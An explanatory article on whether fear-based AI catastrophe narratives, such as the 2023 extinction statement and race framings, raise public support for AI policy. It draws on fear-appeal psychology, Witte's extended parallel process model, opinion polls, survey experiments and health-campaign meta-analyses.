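# How fear-based catastrophe narratives affect public support for AI risk policy

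## What counts as a fear-based catastrophe narrative about AI, and how is its effect measured?

A catastrophe narrative about artificial intelligence (AI) is a story in which the technology leads to mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Scientists, company heads, campaigners and politicians have all told such stories since ChatGPT was released in November 2022, many of them hoping to win support for protective laws. Whether the stories win that support is a question for psychology and opinion research, separate from whether they are true.

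The best-known example is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

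Someone who accepts this statement has agreed to little more than a ranking. They still do not know how likely extinction is, how it would happen, which law would help, or what they could do themselves. The only hint of a remedy is the word "mitigating", which implies that the risk can be reduced. The organisers wanted only to open up discussion and make it common knowledge that many experts take the worst risks seriously. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, also called for guardrails, new institutions and global action, and cited past cooperation over nuclear war as a precedent, but named no specific measure. Two months earlier, the signatories of an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had been more specific, calling for a pause in the training of the most powerful systems. According to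 *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), they also warned that competition was tempting companies to cut corners on safety.

### Three stories with different culprits

In the loss-of-control narrative, the danger comes from the AI itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. People usually read the 2023 statement as describing this scenario, although its one sentence does not specify how AI would cause extinction.

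In the misuse narrative, terrorists, criminals or hostile governments use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, or to cripple essential services through cyberattacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons.

The rival-country narrative is about losing the AI race to another country. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call its strong form the "dominance doctrine", the view that the first state to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses the best human minds in every domain) gains enough military superiority to disarm everyone else easily. They contrast it with an "extinction doctrine", whose adherents expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence. The two camps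 largely agree about how fast AI will advance but disagree about whether the people who build a superintelligence could control it. This matters for policy because someone who thinks their own government could control such a system has a reason to hurry, while someone who thinks nobody could has a reason to stop everyone, including their own side.

American officials and companies often tell the rival-country story. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives the examples of the White House's AI action plan, whose title begins *Winning the Race*, and a submission to the government in which OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the idea of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed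 and promoted by US-associated actors". Even if he is right, the story could become true, since China may feel compelled to race once the story takes hold.

A rival's victory is a catastrophe in the sense defined above only if it ends in mass death or the rival then loses control of its AI. Much race talk is about lesser stakes, such as markets or prestige. But rivalry can also be a frame, meaning the aspect of an issue that a message emphasises, for either of the other two stories. A speaker can describe an AI-designed pathogen as something every country faces alike (a shared-threat frame) or as something China will do to us (a national-threat frame).

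Some frightening AI stories are not catastrophe narratives. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in 2020. The scholars sorted negative stories into the "existentially spectacular", where AI outgrows human intelligence and takes over, and the "individually threatening", where it endangers someone's livelihood or safety. Stories about lost jobs belong to the second group, and researchers often use them as a comparison when testing extinction warnings.

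The word "narrative" does not imply that a warning is false. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests on Lex Fridman's long-form interview podcast had said about AI. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts, which surveys of the public cannot settle, and in their beliefs about causes. They differed much less in their values.

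### A frightening story is not yet a fear appeal

Health campaigners have used fear for decades, in a technique they call the "fear appeal". *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* defines a fear appeal as a message that presents a serious threat and recommends an effective way to reduce it. A poster showing a diseased lung and the number of a stop-smoking service is one example. The 2023 statement presents a threat but recommends no way to reduce it, so it does not meet this definition.

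The leading theory of fear messages holds that how people react to a threat depends on efficacy, the belief that a response would work and that they can carry it out. Without that belief, they may try to manage their fear rather than the danger. Evidence from health campaigns that recommend a response therefore does not transfer directly to AI warnings that name none.

The rival-country story fits better with securitisation, a theory from political science. According to the summary in *From Emotion to Expression* (Shankaran, Lapesa and Wagner, 2026), a leader presents something as an existential threat to the nation, and if the public accepts this, extraordinary measures become legitimate. The public only has to allow those measures, whereas people who hear a health message have to act themselves.

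In research on fear appeals, "fear" describes how much threat a message depicts, not what the audience feels, as *Affect-inducing cues in risk messages* makes clear. Shankaran and colleagues point out that the feeling is considerably harder to observe than the text. A grim headline may bore people, so researchers who want to know whether it frightened them have to ask.

### From feeling a threat to passing a law

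People who disagree about whether AI warnings work are sometimes talking about different outcomes, so it helps to arrange those outcomes in order.

| Rung | What it is | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived threat | How severe people think the danger is, and how likely it is to reach them | "How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction?" |
| Worry | The feeling that goes with the belief | "How worried are you about this?" |
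| Policy support | What people say they favour when someone asks about a specific measure | "Do you support or oppose a pause?" |
| Salience | How high people rank AI among all the issues they care about | "What are the most important problems facing the country?" |
| Mobilisation | Action for a policy | Petitions, messages to representatives, votes cast on the issue |
| Law | A binding measure | Statutes, regulations, treaties |

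Five policies come up again and again on the third rung:

- mandatory testing, which would oblige developers to check a model for dangerous abilities before release;
- a pause, which would halt the development of more powerful systems for a time;
- a ban on superintelligence, which would make building it illegal;
- export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips or models to rival countries;
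- treaties, in which states bind one another to common limits.

A narrative can change one measure of its effect without changing the next, and it may fail to change even the most basic one. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked about likelihood and impact separately in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*. American voters and AI experts both rated existential risks as far less likely but far more damaging than economic or ethical ones, so a warning that only stresses how terrible extinction would be repeats what people already believe.

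Research on vaccines suggests that fear messages are less likely to change intentions than attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (Limbu and Huhmann, 2024) reviewed 54 studies. Fear messages had a statistically significant effect in nine of the 13 that looked at attitudes to vaccination, but in only 18 of the 38 that looked at intentions to get vaccinated. Counting significant results is crude because a small study can easily miss a real effect, but the drop is in the expected direction.

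For AI, the widest gap seems to be between policy support and salience. Most people favour strong regulation when pollsters ask about it. Yet *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in June 2025 surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. The paper argues that officials and lobbyists influence the outcome more than voters do when an issue ranks low. Politicians risk little by ignoring support that is so easy to express.

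Governments can also act without public pressure. By May 2024, a year after the extinction statement, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, although no mass movement had demanded one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* offers a possible explanation. In its model, a moratorium on superintelligence serves a state's own interest when losing control would do enough harm, so leaders who come to fear that harm have a reason to cooperate. The sequence of events fits this explanation but cannot prove it. A warning that doesn't move the public may still influence a few hundred officials, and a survey of the public would not detect that.

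### Polls

An opinion poll asks a sample of people the same questions to estimate what the whole population thinks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed 400 registered American voters and asked, among other things, whether AI development should pause, slow down, continue at its current pace or accelerate. With 400 people, chance alone can shift a percentage by about five points either way. Results also depend on who answers. The same researchers emailed 8,000 AI experts and 120 agreed to take part, and nobody knows how the other 7,880 would have replied.

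*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed seven countries and found that people who see AI as a high risk are more supportive of regulation. Polls cannot show why people hold an opinion. Fear may produce the support, a cautious temperament may produce both the fear and the support, or people who already want regulation may describe the risk as high to justify it. Repeating a poll every few months does not solve the problem, because people hear warnings, use new products, and read about layoffs in the same period between polls.

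Asking people the same questions before and after a single event makes it a little easier to isolate the event's effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) did this at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, measuring perceived risk, people's confidence in their answers and the priority they gave to the problem. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, and there was no comparison group that answered the questions twice without hearing it.

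### Survey experiments and the effect size d

Survey experiments provide a comparison group by randomly assigning people to different messages and then asking everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, temperament and everything else, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the messages caused the difference. A University of Zurich team ran three such experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present-day harms such as disinformation.

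Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, d:

d = (average of the message group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. Suppose people rate a pause on AI from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favour). People who read an extinction warning average 55, people who read something unrelated average 50, and the standard deviation is 25. The effect size, d, is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, so d = 5 ÷ 25 = 0.2, which is small by convention. The two groups' answers overlap by about 92 per cent. But if the answers follow a bell curve and anyone above 50 counts as a supporter, support is 58 per cent among those who read the warning and 50 per cent among the others, a difference most campaigners would welcome.

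Small effects take large samples to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a d of 0.2, researchers need roughly 390 people in each group. With 100 in each, they have that chance only for effects of about 0.4 or more. A non-significant result in a small experiment is therefore weak evidence that a message has no effect.

Measuring effects in standard deviations (d) lets us compare changes in intention with changes in behavior. The meta-analysis *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change? (2006)* pooled 47 experiments in which a treatment had strengthened people's intentions. Intentions changed by an average of d = 0.66 and behavior by d = 0.36, a little over half as much. The drop from intention to behavior may well be larger in politics, where a person who intends to support a law still needs an opportunity to act.

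Survey experiments don't reproduce how people normally encounter messages. Participants read a message because researchers show it to them, usually once, and answer questions minutes later. Outside the survey, they might have scrolled past it or heard a rebuttal the same day. What an experiment tests also depends on the comparison. Researchers can compare an extinction warning with no message to test whether it has an effect, or with a message about jobs to test whether it works better than that alternative.

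### Forced-choice message tests

Campaigners often have to choose among many possible messages, and they have a cheaper tool for this. Trippenbach and colleagues used a version called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of the messages at random and picked the most and least compelling, so each respondent saw each message about three times on average. A message that people pick as most compelling about as often as least compelling scores near zero.

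People who rate messages one at a time tend to give them all high marks, and forcing a choice avoids this. But the resulting scores are purely relative, so one message would come first even if all 18 reduced support for regulation. No group went without a message, so the test cannot show that any message changed anyone's mind. The researchers wanted to learn what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but respondents only judged which message was compelling, and that falls well short of taking either action.

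With only three messages per theme, one badly worded message can also make the whole theme look ineffective. One of the mental-health messages, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, scored so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. Without it, the theme scored around zero.

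## Why does a frightening message lead some people to act and others to deny or give up?

In an early test of frightening messages, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach (1953) divided 200 Connecticut high-school students into four groups and gave three of them a 15-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene, according to the summary in *Attitude and Opinion Change*. Each version of the lecture gave the same facts about tooth decay and the same advice. The strong version stressed pain, disease and bodily damage, the moderate version described the same dangers more factually, and the minimal version rarely mentioned them. Students learned the facts equally well from all three. A week later, those who heard the minimal version had followed the advice most closely, while those who heard the strong version had not significantly changed how they looked after their teeth.

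Janis and Feshbach thought of fear as an unpleasant tension that people want to end. If the advice in a message relieves the tension, people accept the advice. If it doesn't, they find relief by ignoring the threat or telling themselves it is minor.

Other researchers soon got the opposite result. *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals* describes a study in which Howard Leventhal and his colleagues persuaded more Yale seniors to get free tetanus shots with a high-fear message than with a moderate one. Boster and Mongeau, in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, found experiments supporting each result. The results may differ because a tetanus shot takes a few minutes and ends the danger, whereas brushing teeth properly takes effort every day for life. That is a guess made after the fact, but later theorists also tried to explain the difference by what a message asks people to do.

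### From fear to beliefs

Ronald Rogers's protection motivation theory (1975) shifted attention from fear to the beliefs behind it: how severe people think a danger is, how vulnerable they feel and whether they think the recommended response works. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Perceived Severity* (2020), Rogers originally proposed that these beliefs multiply, which means that if any of them is zero, the motivation to act is zero too. For example, people would not take precautions against a disease they think is harmless, or take a pill they think is useless.

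Experiments did not support the multiplication, so in 1983 Rogers added severity and vulnerability instead. He still expected threat and efficacy to interact, with the effect of one depending on the level of the other. The question remains open, partly because multiplication is hard to detect. The psychologist Neil Weinstein warned that researchers comparing groups would have difficulty detecting it with fewer than 400 people.

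Rogers's theory also includes the rewards of carrying on as before and the drawbacks of changing. Both matter for AI, because someone who uses a chatbot at work every day has something to lose from a pause, however seriously they take the warning.

But people who reject a message still respond to their fear. According to *Threat, efficacy, and the ambivalent role of COVID-19 news*, Leventhal proposed in 1970 that people process a threat along two separate pathways. In one they try to control the danger, and in the other they try to control the fear.

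### Witte's model, step by step

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, combined these ideas in the extended parallel process model. She introduced it in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), partly to explain why fear appeals fail. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) describes how the model works.

People first make a threat appraisal, judging how severe the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If the danger seems trivial or irrelevant, they give the message no further thought. Witte gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 American officials urged 80 million households to test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, but few people responded because most believed their own homes were safer than average. Those who suspected a serious problem were more inclined to test.

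If the threat seems serious, people next judge whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out, a step called efficacy appraisal. When a message doesn't address these questions, they rely on past experience and existing beliefs. Readers of the 2023 extinction statement, for example, had to judge for themselves whether anyone can control AI.

In Witte's model, people then weigh perceived threat against perceived efficacy. If efficacy outweighs threat, they try to control the danger by changing their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. If threat outweighs efficacy, they try to control their fear. Perceived threat determines how strongly people react, and perceived efficacy determines whether they try to control the danger or their fear.

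Witte calls the point where perceived threat exceeds perceived efficacy the critical point. People with high efficacy never reach it, so a scarier message motivates them more. People with almost no efficacy reach it as soon as they notice the threat. Those in between respond well to scarier messages until the danger starts to look insurmountable, then give up.

### Two readers of the same warning

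Witte and her colleagues turned the model into a questionnaire, the Risk Behavior Diagnosis scale, which health workers can use to find out where an audience stands. Respondents rate their agreement with statements about threat and efficacy. The researcher adds up each set and subtracts:

discriminating value = efficacy score − threat score

A positive value predicts danger control, and a negative value predicts fear control.

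Suppose two people, Maria and Tom, read an article that warns humans could lose control of advanced AI and recommends mandatory testing of new models. They then rate the statements below from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements are adapted from the skin-cancer items in *Examples of items from Dr. Kim Witte* (Witte, 2010), and the ratings are invented.

| Statement | Maria | Tom |
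|---|---|---|
| It is likely that an AI catastrophe will happen | 4 | 4 |
| I am at risk from an AI catastrophe | 4 | 4 |
| An AI catastrophe would be severe | 7 | 7 |
| AI is a serious threat | 6 | 6 |
| **Threat score** | **21** | **21** |
| Mandatory testing is effective in preventing a catastrophe | 6 | 1 |
| A testing law would make people safer | 7 | 2 |
| I am able to help get such a law passed | 5 | 5 |
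| Helping would be easy for me | 5 | 5 |
| **Efficacy score** | **23** | **13** |
| **Discriminating value** | **+2** | **−8** |

Maria and Tom are equally worried and equally confident that they could help pass a testing law, but only Maria thinks it would work. The model predicts that she will support testing and that Tom will look for a way to stop feeling afraid.

If the newspaper prints a scarier version that raises each reader's two answers about likelihood from 4 to 6, the threat score rises to 25, and Maria's score falls to −2 and Tom's to −12. This pushes Maria past her critical point and Tom further past his. A paragraph explaining how testing would prevent a disaster might have raised Tom's score instead.

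Subtracting threat from efficacy is less precise than it looks because it measures only the gap between the scores, not how high they are. A third reader who scores 8 on threat and 10 on efficacy also gets +2, but someone who feels so little threat would probably do nothing.

The zero point is also a problem. In her own studies, Witte standardised the scores by measuring each person against the sample average. About half of any sample then comes out negative, however frightened or confident it is as a whole. In her pilot study of 40 students, 20 had positive values and 19 had negative ones. After reading an AIDS prevention message, those with positive values had significantly more favourable attitudes to condoms. They also had stronger intentions to use them, but that difference was not statistically significant. Witte presented the results as preliminary.

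Raw scores avoid that problem but depend on how people use the scale. Gould, Watt and colleagues (2014), in *Using the risk behaviour diagnosis scale to understand Australian Aboriginal smoking*, surveyed 121 smokers and found that 102 had negative values. According to the formula, those 102 should have been avoiding the subject, but 63 of them had a high intention to quit, and people with negative values were more likely to intend to quit than people with positive ones. Sorting people by whether each score was high or low gave better results. The 54 smokers who scored high on both threat and efficacy were the most clearly motivated, but the 39 with high threat and low efficacy, like Tom, showed no unusual amount of fear control.

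*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* reports that a review by Lucy Popova found unequivocal support for none of the model's 12 propositions. The broad claim that efficacy matters has more support than the claim that people switch to fear control at a critical point.

### Denial, avoidance, reactance and fatalism

Fear control can take several forms. They look different in a survey, and a campaigner would have to answer them differently.

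| Reaction | What the person does | What they might say about AI | Likely survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Puts the risk unrealistically low | "That's science fiction" | Low likelihood |
| Avoidance | Tries not to think about it | "I'd rather not read about that" | "Don't know", or no answer |
| Reactance | Resists what feels like pressure | "They're trying to scare me into this" | Calls the message manipulative, may oppose the policy |
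| Fatalism | Accepts the danger but believes nothing can prevent it | "It's coming whatever we do" | High likelihood, little faith in any policy |

People can have several defensive reactions to the same frightening message. *Defensive Reactions to Threatening Health Messages* (Dillard, Meczkowski and Yang, 2018) surveyed 849 Americans during the 2014 Ebola outbreak in Dallas and 311 about indoor tanning. People who had one defensive reaction tended to have others too, although the reactions were too distinct to count as a single trait. This suggests that one reaction does not relieve fear enough to make the others unnecessary. The same person may call AI warnings exaggerated and also say that nobody can stop what is coming.

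Denial is hard to measure for AI because researchers have to know the real risk before they can call an estimate unrealistic. Dillard and colleagues left denial out of their Ebola survey for a similar reason. Most Americans did have virtually no chance of catching the disease, so believing this was not denial. Experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe, so a low estimate may be denial or a considered opinion.

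The psychologist Jack Brehm argued in 1966 that people who feel someone is restricting their choices want to restore them, sometimes by doing the opposite of what they are told. Witte measures this response, called reactance, by asking people whether a message was manipulative, misleading or exploitative. Such suspicion may be reasonable when the people issuing an AI warning also run companies that sell AI. Adding evidence that the danger is real won't help much if the reader objects to the messenger.

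The National Cancer Institute defines fatalism as the belief that the individual can do nothing to control an outcome, while Dillard and colleagues define it as the belief that nothing can be done at all. The difference is small for cancer but matters for AI, because a person can be sure that they have no influence over AI and still think a treaty would work. The wording of survey questions matters too. A well-informed person with no fatalistic feelings could agree with one of the Ebola items, "Some people are going to contract Ebola no matter what".

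### Terror management theory

An extinction warning is also a reminder of death. In 1986, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues proposed terror management theory to explain how people cope with such reminders. They argued that people keep the fear of death in check by believing in a culture that gives life meaning and will outlast them, and by living up to its standards. A reminder of death should therefore make people defend that culture more fiercely. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something else. Everyone then judges an author who praises their country and one who criticises it.

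If the theory is right, people who read that AI could kill everyone might cling more tightly to their nation, religion or party instead of weighing policies. Some campaign researchers use the theory to explain why extinction messages perform poorly.

The evidence for terror management theory has weakened badly. In 2010, a meta-analysis by Burke and colleagues estimated a large average effect of death reminders (d = 0.82). In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues later repeated one of the classic experiments, with and without help from the original researchers, and could not reproduce the result. Across 21 laboratories and more than 2,000 participants, the average effect was 0.07, with a margin of error that included zero. In *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), Chen, Benjamin and colleagues reviewed between 643 and 825 studies, using several methods to correct for journals'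 tendency to publish positive results. A Replication Index blog post on their review, *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), suggests that it may be the end of the theory.

Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested 3,447 people in 22 laboratories and confirmed one part of terror management theory, that reminders of death make thoughts of death come to mind more easily. The effect was strongest immediately afterwards, whereas the theory's supporters had usually expected it to appear after a delay. An extinction warning may well make people think about dying, but there is little reliable evidence that it then makes them defend their culture, so the theory is a poor basis for predicting how they will vote on AI.

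### The economic case for giving up

Fatalism can arise without fear. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that even a calm person who expects extinction has less reason to invest in preventing it.

Economists say that people discount the future, meaning that they value a benefit less the longer they have to wait for it. One reason is that they may die first. People who care about their descendants can partly set this reason aside, because their children will enjoy what they do not. Extinction leaves no descendants, so the whole risk counts. For someone who cares about their family line as much as themselves, in a population of constant size and with no other reason to discount, the formula is:

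value today = benefit × (1 − M)^t

Here M is the person's estimate of the yearly chance of extinction, and t is the number of years until the benefit arrives. If M is 0.1 per cent, a benefit that arrives in 50 years keeps 0.999^50, or about 95 per cent, of its value. If a warning convinces the person that M is 2 per cent, the benefit keeps only 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. The higher believed risk works like a higher interest rate, so long-term projects that looked worthwhile no longer do.

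Prevention differs from other long-term projects because it lowers the annual risk, M. If every year of human life is equally good, the same formula gives all future years a total value of 1/M. The future is then worth 1,000 good years to an optimist who believes the risk is 0.1 per cent, but only 50 to a pessimist who believes it is 2 per cent. Cutting the risk by 0.05 percentage points for a single year is worth half a year to the optimist (0.0005 × 1,000) and about nine days to the pessimist (0.0005 × 50), so the paradox holds for small, temporary improvements.

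It reverses for a law that would permanently cut the risk from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The pessimist gains 950 good years, while the optimist, who thinks the risk is already that low, gains nothing. Growiec and Prettner make the same exception, since their argument fails if people believe that a particular measure, such as a pause, would succeed. Their model does not include fear, but its result is close to Witte's conclusion that whether belief in the danger helps or hurts depends on belief in the remedy.

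The assumption of a constant yearly risk also matters, because many AI warnings describe a dangerous transition that humanity might get through. If the risk is 2 per cent a year for ten years and 0.1 per cent a year after that, the future is worth about 826 good years instead of 50, which makes getting through the transition safely very valuable. People also discount the future for reasons other than extinction. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments that puts adults' average discount rate at about 33 per cent a year, so a further 2 per cent is unlikely to change anyone's behaviour much. They offer no evidence that hearing about extinction makes people more impatient, so the paradox is a hypothesis about the public that researchers could test.

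### When the remedy is a law

Fear-appeal theory developed around actions one person can take, such as brushing their teeth or wearing sunscreen, but nobody can pass a law alone. The nearest well-studied case is the pandemic, and *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* applies these theories to restrictions that governments imposed. Those restrictions still required people to change their own behaviour every day, whereas a law on testing AI models would mostly require companies to change what they do.

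For AI policy, self-efficacy matters less than collective efficacy, the belief that people acting together can get a law passed. Response efficacy, the belief that the law would protect them, is also harder to achieve, because people have to believe that the legislature will pass it, regulators will enforce it, companies will obey it and other countries will do something similar. Someone who gives each of these four steps an independent 70 per cent chance should give all four together only a 24 per cent chance (0.7^4). People who distrust their government will put the first two steps lower still, so a warning can convince them that AI is dangerous and still fail to win their support for a law.

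People near French nuclear power stations seem to have been more interested in how they would be protected than in the risk of an accident. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, European authorities issued reassurances about the safety of their reactors. Witte cites a poll near the stations at Chinon and Civaux in which 11 per cent wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40 per cent wanted to know what measures would protect the public if one happened.

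Witte's categories also need changing. She counts angry protest by people living near a reactor as reactance, and therefore as fear control. That makes sense if the recommended response is to follow an evacuation plan. But if the recommended response is a new law, protest is one of the main ways to get it, so researchers should count a march for mandatory testing as an attempt to control the danger. They could distinguish such a march from simple anger by asking protesters which measure they want and whether they think it would work.

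People need no self-efficacy to state support for a policy in a survey. Tom might tick "support" for mandatory testing even though he expects his answer to change nothing, because ticking a box takes almost no effort. Doubts about their own influence should therefore deter people much more from writing to a representative than from endorsing a policy, which could partly explain why support for AI regulation is broad but shallow.

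Raising people's sense of influence may also be difficult. In *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, Engelbrecht, van der Laan and colleagues (2022) had students read an interactive story about the harm caused by heavy drinking. Among the 123 students analysed, those with more self-efficacy, meaning confidence that they could drink less, had stronger intentions to do so. But letting readers control how the story ended did not increase their self-efficacy. If an interactive story did not make students more confident that they could turn down a drink, a closing line that tells readers to contact their representative is unlikely to convince them that they can change the law.

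## How well do fear messages work in health campaigns?

Health researchers have tested frightening messages since the 1950s, on subjects from tooth decay to HIV, so they know far more about fear than researchers who study AI warnings do. Single experiments often produce conflicting results, as Janis and Feshbach's dental lecture and Leventhal's tetanus study did. Researchers therefore run meta-analyses, which average the effect sizes of many experiments and give more weight to the more precise ones. The average depends on which experiments they include, and much of the argument about whether fear works is about that choice.

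### A small average effect

In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues screened 430 reports and kept 127, which covered 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each included experiment compared people shown a message designed to frighten with people shown something milder or nothing, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. When an experiment measured more than one of these, Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged the results so that each sample counted once.

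The average effect was d = 0.29, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.35. To see what that means, pick one person at random who saw the frightening message and one who did not. If answers follow a bell curve, the chance that the person who saw the message scores higher is:

chance = Φ(d ÷ √2) = Φ(0.205) ≈ 58 per cent

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. A message with no effect would give 50 per cent. On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, d = 0.29 is a shift of about seven points.

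Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, called the change "significant though small" in PsyPost's *Fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all*, but said that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change". The second claim is hard to reconcile with an effect of 0.29. If 10 per cent of people would have changed without the message, an effect of that size would raise the figure to about 16 per cent. The figure would double only if fewer than about 1.5 per cent would have changed anyway.

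The messages had a much larger effect on fear itself, averaging d = 1.00 across the 71 samples where researchers asked people how afraid they felt. Road-safety research shows the same gap. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled 13 experiments with 3,044 people and found that threatening messages strongly raised drivers' fear (a correlation of 0.64, equivalent to a d of about 1.7). But the driving-safety messages in Tannenbaum's collection had an average effect of only 0.11 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, with a margin of error that included zero. Evidence that an AI warning makes people more worried is therefore very weak evidence that it will change what they support or do.

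### Why two groups of researchers disagree

Kim Witte's model predicts that fear works when people believe in the remedy and backfires when they don't. Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, concluded that the evidence fitted the model. Strong fear messages persuaded people more than weak ones, strong fear combined with a high-efficacy message produced the most behaviour change, and strong fear combined with a low-efficacy message produced the most defensiveness. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, point out that the evidence for these combinations is weakened because Witte and Allen compared them with an ordinary statistical test rather than one designed for meta-analysis.

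*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) used stricter criteria. It included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently, which takes at least four groups, one for each combination of a mild or frightening warning with weak or strong advice. The experiments also had to measure behaviour, not just attitudes or intentions. Six studies qualified. On the blog Sciencer (2016), one of the three researchers argued that earlier reviewers had chosen studies too loosely, and that only experiments that also strengthen people's confidence that they can remove the threat can show whether fear is effective.

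In those six studies, threat changed behaviour when efficacy was high (d = 0.31). Bigsby and Albarracín report that the overall effect of fear on behaviour in the same meta-analysis was 0.11, small enough to be due to chance.

| Meta-analysis | Experiments included | Size | Outcomes | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | Fear messages of different strengths | 8 to 24 studies behind each efficacy result | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | Strong fear with high efficacy changed behaviour most |
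| Peters and colleagues | Threat and efficacy varied independently | 6 studies | Behaviour only | Threat worked when efficacy was high (d = 0.31) |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | More frightening message against a milder one or none | 248 samples, 27,372 people | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour, averaged | d = 0.29 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | The same, if the report showed what the message told people about efficacy | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | Intentions and behaviour | d = 0.31, larger when the message explained that the remedy works |

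Tannenbaum and Peters can both be right about the same data. Suppose a warning has an effect of 0.58 on the half of an audience that believes it can deal with the danger (high efficacy), and no effect on the other half. The average effect is 0.29. Tannenbaum would report that the message works, and Peters would report that it works only when efficacy is high.

Tannenbaum's team tested whether efficacy mattered by sorting the messages rather than the people who received them. Fear messages that didn't mention efficacy still had an average effect of 0.21, which the team took as evidence against the prediction that such messages backfire. But a smoker who reads a leaflet about lung cancer already knows that quitting would help, whether or not the leaflet mentions it. The result therefore doesn't show how fear messages affect people who lack efficacy.

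The stricter rule leaves only six studies, a weak basis for a general law because one or two unusual results could change the average. It also excludes nearly all the research on attitudes and intentions. Tannenbaum's team answer the complaint about outcomes by reporting that attitudes, intentions and behaviour gave consistent results when analysed separately. Bigsby and Albarracín left attitudes out altogether and still found an average effect of 0.31.

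In 2018 Kok, Peters, Ruiter and two colleagues argued that the belief in fear appeals was false. According to Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, they argued that no convincing experiment shows that fear appeals work on people without high self-efficacy, and that smokers have little confidence that they can quit. According to *Change of risk behaviour in young people*, an evaluation of an injury-prevention programme for teenagers, they were also unconvinced by studies that supported frightening pictures on cigarette packets, because those studies had not taken self-efficacy into account.

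Other researchers published seven replies within months. *Change of risk behaviour in young people* describes the replies as criticism of Kok and colleagues for taking a one-sided view of the literature, and one reply argued that picture warnings do increase quitting. Teye-Kwadjo (2022), in *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?*, misreads several of these replies by counting them as support for an emerging consensus against fear appeals.

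The two sides agree that a frightening message has at best a small effect on people who doubt they can do anything, unless something also raises their confidence. They disagree about whether the message on its own does a little good, nothing or harm. A weak effect can be worth having if a message is cheap and reaches millions of people, but a message that backfired at that scale would be a serious mistake.

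### Fear, advice or both?

In Tannenbaum's analysis, fear messages that included an efficacy statement had about twice the effect of those without one (0.43 against 0.21). Some of the 0.43 may come from the efficacy statement itself rather than from a stronger response to fear, because comparison groups that saw no message missed the statement as well as the fear.

Bigsby and Albarracín looked more closely at which kind of advice helped. Four coders recorded whether each message raised, undermined or did not address people's confidence in the remedy (response efficacy) and in their own ability to use it (self-efficacy).

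| What the frightening message told people | Average effect, d |
|---|---|
| The remedy works | 0.35 |
| Nothing about whether the remedy works | 0.18 |
| The remedy may not work | 0.23 |
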